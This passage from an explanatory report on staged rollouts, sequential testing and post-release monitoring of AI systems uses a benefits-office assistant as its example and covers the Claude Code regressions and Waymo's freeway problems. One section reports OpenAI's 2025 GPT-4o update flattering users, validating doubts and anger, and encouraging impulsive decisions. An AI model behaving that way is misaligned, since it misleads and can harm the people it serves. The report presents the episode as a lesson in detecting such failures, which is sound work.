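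The waiting period should include the busiest hours, since some faults appear only under heavy load. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends giving changed instructions to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. For the office, 5% of traffic over 48 hours is about 143 questions. That is enough to notice an outage, but too few to distinguish an error rate of 3.5% from one of 5%, since the first would produce about five wrong replies and the second about seven.

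A new version can replace the old one for only some kinds of request. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a scheme that routes each kind separately, so the new version could handle routine questions while the old one still handles urgent ones.

### Catching breakage and measuring quality

A 5% stage is useful for catching breakage. Suppose a faulty database link makes one reply in five fail. The new version receives about 71 questions a day, and there is a 99.6% chance that at least one of the first 25 replies fails. Even if nobody noticed for a week, about 100 replies would fail, compared with 2,000 in a full release.

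Measuring a modest loss of quality takes far more data. To detect a rise in errors from 3.5% to 5% with 80% power, the formula for two separate groups gives about 2,830 reviewed replies in each:

| Share on the new version | Its questions per week | Time to collect 2,830 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 5.7 weeks |
| 10% | 1,000 | 2.8 weeks |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4 days |

Staying at 5% until the result is clear doesn't protect residents, and the office gets the result five weeks later. In every row, the new version answers 2,830 questions, so it gives about 42 extra wrong replies if it really has the higher error rate.

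Many teams keep a new version at a small share of users for too long. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, report that LinkedIn ran over 5,000 experiments a year and that its teams spent about as long at 5% of users (6 days) as at 50% (6.5 days). They advise teams to leave the small stage as soon as the risk looks low, without waiting for a significant result, and then stay at an even split for at least a week. A shorter test gives too much weight to the heaviest users, and people's first reactions to a new design may fade. The office should therefore run the even split for a full week, although four days would supply enough questions.

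Checking 5,660 replies would take the advisers 283 hours, so their time limits the test more than the traffic does. A paired comparison on recorded questions can usually measure a change in the error rate with fewer checks. The office may prefer to judge correctness that way and use the live comparison to measure residents' reactions, such as how many repeat a question. It can count these reactions automatically for all 10,000 questions.

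The even split matters more for urgent questions. At 5% of traffic, the new version answers only 25 of them a week. Detecting a rise in the error rate on urgent questions from 12% to 18% takes about 550 of them in each group, which would take 22 weeks at 5% of traffic and just over two weeks at half.

The office can also set the size of each stage by how much harm it is willing to risk, as *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) proposes. Suppose the office will accept at most 50 extra wrong replies. While the results suggest that the error rate may have risen by as much as 10 percentage points, the next stage should handle no more than 500 questions. Once the results rule out a rise of more than 2 points, the next stage can handle up to 2,500.

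### How many measures to watch

*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), an analysis of 1,296 experiments at the music service Spotify, distinguishes A/B tests from rollouts. An A/B test is a randomised comparison used to decide whether a change is worth releasing, so at least one "success" measure has to improve. In a rollout, the team already intends to release the change and checks only that no "guardrail" measure falls by more than the team will tolerate. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) adds "deterioration" measures, such as the share of users whose app crashes, which trigger an alarm if they get significantly worse.

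When any one of several measures can raise an alarm, each added measure makes a false alarm more likely, just as each added topic does in comparisons on many topics. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which for 12 measures divides the 5% threshold by 12. Guardrails need a different remedy, because a release must pass all of them. If a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent guardrails, it has only a 41% chance of passing all four. The team can raise that chance by collecting more data or using fewer guardrails. Google suggests watching perhaps a dozen measures at most, starting with those that best reflect problems users would notice.

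### When waiting does harm

While the office waits, most residents stay on the old version. This can harm them if the old version is getting worse. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of updating prediction models as their data changed. The paper's own policy put every retrained model through a two-stage canary and returned to the old model if the new one did worse. When retraining counted as no worse than a single wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams.

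The experiment's scoring treats all errors as equally bad, so it gives no extra credit for preventing a rare disaster. Still, the experiment is a good argument against staging every change. The office can release a corrected rent ceiling to everyone at once because it knows the old figure is wrong, but it can't be as sure that a new model is better than the old one.

Sadeghian and colleagues' policy also treats rollbacks differently depending on their cause. After a rollback caused by corrupted data, it blocks further updates until the data recover or a long time limit expires. After one caused by poor quality, it allows another update sooner if the old model is performing badly enough.

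### Looking at the results early

Staff watching a release will want to check the results every day, but a standard test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if they apply it once. If they apply it at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first *p*-value below 0.05, they will stop a harmless release 14.2% of the time, according to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*. With 100 checks, this rises to 37.4%. The rate grows more slowly than it would with tests on separate data, because each check includes the data from earlier checks.

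Group-sequential methods set a stricter threshold at each look, so that the false-alarm rate over all the looks together is 5%. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe several patterns. The Pocock method uses the same threshold each time, while the O'Brien–Fleming method is extremely strict at first and close to 0.05 at the end. With five looks, the office would stop if the *p*-value fell below these values:

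| Look | Replies checked in each group | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 566 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 1,132 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 1,698 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 2,264 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2,830 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Suppose at the second look the advisers have found 58 wrong replies from the new version and 38 from the old one. The *p*-value is 0.037, so an office would stop the release if it used the uncorrected threshold, but would continue the release under either correction.

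To keep 80% power, the office would have to plan for about 23% more replies with Pocock's thresholds, but only about 3% more with O'Brien–Fleming's. But staff would catch a large regression sooner with Pocock's, which seems the better choice when residents are at risk. With a later refinement called alpha spending, staff can change the number and timing of the looks, as long as they don't base those choices on the results so far.

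Always-valid methods let the office check the results after every reply. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) sets out the idea for online experiments. A common version keeps a running ratio. It divides the probability of the results so far if the two versions differ, averaged over a range of possible differences, by their probability if the versions are equally good. The ratio starts at 1, and if there is no difference, its expected value stays at 1, like a player's money in a fair game. A player who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The office can therefore stop the release as soon as the ratio reaches 20, and its false-alarm rate will be at most 5% however often it checks.

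Netflix adopted always-valid tests after its developers kept reusing tests designed to be run once. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a bug that stopped some devices from playing videos. The new test detected it in 11 seconds, whereas the earlier method would have taken at least 30 minutes. The new tests compare the whole spread of results, not just the average. This would suit the office, since the average reply time can stay the same while a few residents start waiting a minute. But the office gets 71 questions a day, so it can't expect to detect problems within seconds.

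Always-valid tests let a team look at the results at any time, but they are less likely to detect a real difference. In simulations with 14 looks, Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* found that group-sequential tests detected a real difference 90% to 93% of the time when the team had predicted the sample size correctly, compared with 67% to 72% for always-valid tests. But when an experiment ran past its planned size, the false-alarm rate for group-sequential tests rose from 5% to 7%. Spotify receives its data in daily batches, which suits group-sequential tests. The office could use them for the replies that advisers check in batches, and an always-valid test for failures that software detects as they happen.

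Neither method automatically accounts for several results from the same person. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* warns that standard sequential tests can then raise too many false alarms.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programming with its Claude models. In early March 2026, users began to report that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced the complaints to three changes, all of them outside the models:

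| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 |
| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 |
| Word limits in the standing instructions | April 16 | April 20 |

The first change was a deliberate one: Anthropic lowered Claude's default effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly weaker results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default, and many complained about the quality. The tests had measured the loss in quality correctly, but Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind.

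The second change contained a bug. When a session had been idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn, so Claude continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. It became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions resumed after a long idle period, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

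The third change was an instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop this small is easy to miss. If it meant solving 57% of tasks instead of 60%, detecting it with 80% power would take about 4,200 tasks in each of two separate groups.

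The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Fortune (2026) reported widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power. The company denies ever degrading its models intentionally. The best outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ (2026), she found that Claude had become more likely to edit code straight away instead of researching it first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she reported closely match those it describes.

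Anthropic plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version, to run broad evaluations on each model whenever the instructions change, and to test the effect of each line. It also plans to add a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce quality. These remedies fit the failures reasonably well, though a gradual release would have caught the second fault only if someone had looked separately at resumed sessions. The API was unaffected, so a customer testing the models through it would not have found these faults.

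### The infrastructure faults of August 2025

A similar episode had occurred the year before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes faults in the systems that run the models. On August 5, software began sending some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. From August 25, a faulty setting on one type of chip occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. At about the same time, a change to the code that picks each next piece of text exposed a hidden bug in other software that sometimes made the system discard the most likely choice.

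Anthropic released changes to small canary groups first, but this didn't prevent the faults from spreading. The routing error initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how the company shared work between servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour on August 31 it affected 16% of requests. A canary for the original change would have shown little, because the error only became common more than three weeks later.

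The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and partly because the evaluations' results varied too much from run to run. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and a plan to run them continuously on the live systems. Seven months later, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported, perhaps because the new faults were in Claude Code rather than in the servers.

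A staged release by the benefits office would not have caught the 2025 faults, because the office would have had no change of its own to release. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) proposes a way for customers to guard against silent changes by suppliers. Customers would write down how the model must behave, test each area of risk separately and block any update that fails. The office can block an update only if its contract lets it choose the model version. Otherwise it has to monitor the live service by continuing to test it.

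### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

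OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, before the release, offline evaluations of the update generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it decided to trust the users' response over the experts' unease. It later called this the wrong decision.

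A longer live test with more users would probably not have helped, because people can enjoy flattery that is bad for them. Training had made the problem worse, because the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI also looked at such ratings in its live tests, and a model that had learned to win approval would do well on them. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

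OpenAI has since decided that behaviour problems can block a release even when the live measures look good, and it has added tests for flattery. An expert who is uneasy about an update can write 50 messages that should bring out the problem and compare the old and new replies. Giving every uneasy expert a veto instead would stop many good updates.

### Which live signals to trust

Crashes, timeouts and missing links are the most dependable early signals, because software can count them without human judgement and they nearly always mean something is broken. They don't catch a fluent reply that gives the wrong rent ceiling. To find those errors, the office needs advisers to do blind checks on a random sample of replies from each version.

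Residents' behaviour after a reply is harder to interpret. Someone who leaves after one reply may have got her answer or given up. A repeated question is a clearer sign of trouble, especially if she asks an adviser the same day. But if an update added advice to confirm deadlines by telephone, calls would increase even though the advice was safer. Before using such a measure to stop a release, the office should read some of the conversations behind it to check that they went badly.

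Approval ratings should carry the least weight. Few people give them, and those who do are judging how the reply felt, often before they know whether it was right. Advisers can still use ratings to find conversations worth reading, but they shouldn't base release decisions on them.

Complaints come late and from an unrepresentative group, but they led Anthropic to its faults in both years. They are much more useful if the office records which version each person was using. Suppose 26 residents complain in the first week, six of them from the 5% on the new version. If both versions were equally likely to cause complaints, six or more of the 26 would come from that group by chance in fewer than one in 500 releases. Residents may complain more readily about anything unfamiliar, so the office should read all six complaints before it switches back, unless one describes serious harm.

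## Monitoring after release and deciding when to test again

The benefits assistant's error rate can rise after a successful release even if nobody changes the assistant. Monitoring means continuing to measure a system while people use it, mainly to find out whether the last test result still holds.

### What can change

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in what counts as a right answer. Suppose a large local employer closes. Many people who have lost their wages write to the office, so urgent questions rise from 5% to 15% of use and routine ones fall from 70% to 60%. The assistant is exactly as good at each kind of question as before:

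| Kind of question | Error rate | Share before | Wrong answers a week before | Share after | Wrong answers a week after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2% | 70% | 140 | 60% | 120 |
| Person's own case | 6% | 25% | 150 | 25% | 150 |
| Urgent hardship | 12% | 5% | 60 | 15% | 180 |
| All | | 100% | 350 | 100% | 450 |

Although the model is unchanged, the overall error rate rises from 3.5% to 4.5%, and three times as many people in hardship get a wrong answer. If the office sends urgent questions to advisers, as its plan requires, the assistant's own error rate hardly changes, but the advisers have to answer 1,500 urgent questions a week instead of 500.

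The right answer can also change while the questions stay the same, for example when the rent ceiling goes up. Users' habits change too. Residents who come to trust the assistant may stop opening the linked rule, or start asking about problems they would once have taken to an adviser. A supplier may also change the model, a search tool or a filter, and the Claude Code regressions showed that a change outside the model can make a system much worse.

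### Four ways to watch the assistant

The most direct method is to check a regular random sample. Each week an adviser checks 100 replies, which takes five hours, and the office investigates if eight or more are wrong. With a true error rate of 3.5%, this gives a false alarm about once every 40 weeks. If a fault pushes the rate to 10%, the first week's sample has a 79% chance of raising the alarm.

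Small changes are much harder to detect. A rise to 4.5% sets off the alarm in only 8% of weeks, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 6,000 checked replies from before the change and 6,000 from after it. At 100 replies a week, that is more than a year of checking before the change and more than a year after it. The weekly sample will also usually miss rare faults, such as the one that affects self-employed residents with lodgers.

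Fixed check questions are better for detecting changes to the system. Every night a program sends the assistant the same 50 questions and checks the amounts, dates and links in the replies. Because the questions stay the same, a lasting fall in the score suggests a change in the system rather than in what residents are asking. If the weekly sample gets worse while the check score stays the same, residents' questions or the rules have probably changed. But fixed questions can't detect problems with new kinds of enquiry, and the assistant will still pass the check if the database and the answer key are both out of date.

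Input-drift measures compare incoming questions with those in the last test, so nobody has to judge the replies. Staff have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in urgent questions from 5% to 15% if they sort about 140 questions from each period, which takes less than an hour. If they then multiply each type's new share by its error rate from the last test and add the results, they get the overall error rate of 4.5% long before they could detect it from the weekly sample.

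One common summary of such a shift is the population stability index, the sum over all strata of

(new share − old share) × ln(new share/old share).

The index here is 0.125, which is a moderate shift by a convention from credit scoring (0.1 to 0.25). It would be just as high if the stratum that grew from 5% had been questions about parking, so staff should also look at the shares. No measure of this kind can detect a changed rule, and one based on shares also misses questions that have become harder within a stratum.

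Complaints and incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but only if someone notices and reports them. Rao and colleagues quote an expert who expected pop-up surveys to be ignored, or answered only by unhappy people. Another expert said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

It takes a long time to find out what happens to residents. If the office takes eight weeks to decide a claim, the assistant will have given 80,000 replies after a faulty update before the first affected claims are decided.

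Some outcomes are never recorded because the assistant's advice prevents them. Suppose the assistant tells 100 residents that they qualify for housing support and 100 others that they don't. In the first group 90 actually qualify, and in the second group 20 do. Everyone in the first group applies and nobody in the second does. From its records, the office can check only the first group, where the assistant was right 90% of the time. Its accuracy across both groups is 85% (170 out of 200), and the records contain none of the 20 people who lost money they were entitled to. The office can find such errors only by having an adviser check a random sample of the cases in which the assistant said no.

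Good advice can also look wrong afterwards because someone acted on it. If the assistant warns a resident that she risks eviction and she acts in time to prevent it, a simple comparison of warnings with outcomes counts the warning as a false alarm. A control group that gets no warnings would solve this, but no office should withhold warnings it believes to be correct. Expert review of the facts known at the time is usually the best substitute.

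### What practitioners told NIST

NIST published the study by Rao and colleagues, numbered AI 800-4, in March 2026. The researchers held three workshops in spring 2025, with 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the material into six categories of monitoring, shown here with an example of each for the benefits assistant:

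| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The weekly sample of replies |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Reply times and failed database searches |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Residents who ask the same thing twice |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Attempts to get another resident's details |
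| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Whether staff keep the required logs |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people's lives | Whether one group has stopped claiming |

Practitioners lacked trusted standards for nearly all of this, had few reliable answer keys for live data, found drift hard to detect and had no settled way to share incidents. Nobody in the supply chain can see the whole system, since the developer of a model often doesn't know how customers use it and the customers can't see inside it. Logs are often spread across several computers and companies. The benefits office can make them easier to match by giving each reply a reference number that appears in the chat log, the database log and the supplier's log.

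Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, which may mean that researchers have neglected them. Security took up a smaller share of the discussions than of the papers. These counts show what experts talk about, not which gaps do the most harm, and the study doesn't test whether any monitoring method works. The search for papers stopped in June 2025, a year before OpenAI published its comparison of forecast and actual misbehaviour.

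### Results that lead to no action

A monitoring programme can produce good figures without leading to any changes. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models and found that 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements.

One reason is that the results are vague. A tester told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising. The team accepted this, but couldn't tell from the comment whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. Even a precise score may have many possible causes. A designer working on municipal services said it was hard to improve a system that scores 4.6 out of ten when nobody knows why.

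Other teams had never agreed on what a bad result would mean. One interviewee asked her colleagues what they would do about a score of 0.5 for "groundedness", which measures whether replies are based on the documents the system retrieved. The best answer she got was "we'll monitor for trends". Nobody would say whether a bad score could lead them to withdraw the product. Another interviewee said that when teams found problems late in development, they released the product anyway and then never found the money to fix them.

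The researchers suggest planning the evaluation together with the product, keeping a shared log of observations and decisions, and changing one thing at a time. These remedies come from the interviewees' accounts, and nobody has yet compared teams that use them with teams that don't. Changing one setting at a time can also miss a fault that appears only when two settings are combined. But the sample of 19 is large enough to show that the problem exists in very different organisations, and planning the evaluation with the product takes little effort.

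The benefits office should decide in advance what it will do if a monitoring measure shows a problem, as the test plan already does for each test. For example, if eight of the 100 replies checked that week are wrong, advisers check another 200 within two days, and a named manager decides whether to go back to the old version. The adviser should also record the cause of each error. The database may hold the wrong rule, the search may have found the wrong entry, the model may have misapplied the right one, or the resident may have left out a fact. If nine of 14 errors come from the search, staff know that rewording the instructions is unlikely to help much.

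### Waymo's crash record

Some failures are so rare that only very heavy use reveals how often they happen. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has one of the largest public records of this kind. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
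|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human baseline takes some work to build:

1. Researchers take police records of crashed passenger vehicles, and estimates of the miles people drive, for the areas where Waymo operates. They leave out freeways.
2. They divide crashed vehicles by miles. Counting crashes instead would be unfair to Waymo, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but uses up the miles of two cars.
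3. They raise the injury rate, because about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.
4. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

The third step is the easiest to question, but without that correction the baseline would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. Location affects the baseline more than the correction does. The human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a single national average would be a poor comparison.

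The baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the figures don't show that the cars are safer than a sober and attentive person. Waymo lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. It doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough. By the zero-failure formula, even 271 million miles without a fatal crash would only support a claim that the rate is below about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

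The comparison is also a poor way to detect a recent rise in injury crashes, because it pools all software versions since the service began. If injury crashes had been twice as frequent as usual over the latest 10 million miles, the 82% would have fallen by only about half a percentage point.

Outside researchers reached a similar result with older data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, analysed the crash reports that companies sent to the US government from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how the researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, then kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. It had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the company's own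 figure. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety criticises the federal reporting system more than the self-driving cars. Companies must report crashes but not how many miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, so nobody can calculate those companies' crash rates. The institute's president, David Harkey, considers the system too weak to monitor a large expansion continuously.

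### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo left freeways out of its comparison because it had driven too few miles on them, and it later had problems there. In May it paused freeway rides to build what it called "recent technical learnings" into its software, Fox Business reported in *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. According to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026), it then filed a recall over 13 incidents in construction zones in April and May and kept the cars off highways until it could update them.

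By November the cars were back on freeways. On November 5, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that the Route 101 encounters caused no collisions or injuries, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets as well. Later that month it issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

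The ban is consistent with the crash figures, because a car can have far fewer injury crashes on city streets and still be dangerous to road workers on a freeway. Nobody was hit in these incidents, so they would not have counted as crashes even if the comparison had covered freeways. A monitoring plan for rare harm therefore needs to count near misses too.

The recurrence is more worrying than any single incident. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department pointed out that cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Presumably either the update didn't cover closures like the one in November, or the tests before the cars returned to freeways included too few of them.

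### Events that should trigger a new test

Rao and colleagues list the criteria for re-evaluation among the field's open questions, so there is no agreed standard to copy. For the benefits assistant, these events are reasonable triggers:

- The supplier changes the model, or the replies to the nightly check questions shift without explanation. The office replays recorded questions through the old and new versions. If the old one is gone, it repeats the full test.
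- The office changes the instructions, tools, filters or database software. Staff run the shared test questions, followed by a replay if the change is large.
- A benefit rule changes. Staff correct the answer key and test cases on both sides of any new threshold.
- Urgent questions reach 15% of use, or a new kind of question reaches 1%. The office recalculates the weighted error rate and samples the new kind as a separate stratum.
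- The assistant gets a new language, a new group of users or a new task. This is a new operating environment, as freeways were for Waymo, and needs its own tests before launch.
- The weekly sample contains eight or more wrong replies. Advisers check more replies to find out whether the rise is real.
- Someone reports a critical error. Advisers take over that kind of question until staff have tested it.
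- Staff repair a fault. They test new variants of it, and similar cases that the repair could have broken.
- Six months pass without any of these. The office draws new questions and repeats the hidden test, because slow drift may never cross a limit.

The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement. Setting the trigger at 15% urgent questions leaves some time to act before the share reaches 20%, where the overall error rate would hit its limit.

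### From failure to test question

Suppose a resident complains that the assistant gave her the wrong deadline for stopping an eviction. Staff first reproduce the error by running the question several times with the same instructions, model version and database. After finding the cause, they turn the complaint into perhaps 20 test questions, as described earlier for past incidents. They add ten to the shared test set and hide the other ten from the developers, to check whether the repair works on questions the developers haven't seen. Finally, staff search the logs for other residents who need a correction.

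These questions should stay out of the random sample that estimates the error rate. If the office added 40 questions based on past failures to 400 random ones, and the assistant got 20 of the 40 and 14 of the 400 wrong, the combined error rate would be 7.7%, although the rate in live use would still be 3.5%. The random sample needs new questions too, but they should be drawn at random from recent logs.

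### Legal duties in the EU and the US

The EU AI Act requires monitoring and retesting of high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. This category probably covers an assistant that helps decide claims, but it may not cover one that only explains the benefit rules.

The Act requires a high-risk system's provider, usually its developer, to have a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An organisation that uses the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the organisation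 has reason to think that the system poses a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. The provider needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to uses such as benefits decisions from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2, 2027 at the latest, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An organisation should check the amended text in the EU's Official Journal before relying on any of these dates.

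In the US, a company that sells a medical device containing AI normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In guidance finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA recommends that the plan include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

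For a model like the kidney classifier that failed on PNG files, such a plan could cover retraining on images in other formats and set a minimum accuracy on new patients. The company could then release each update that met this minimum without a new application. These plans are optional, and a change outside the approved plan may still need a new application.
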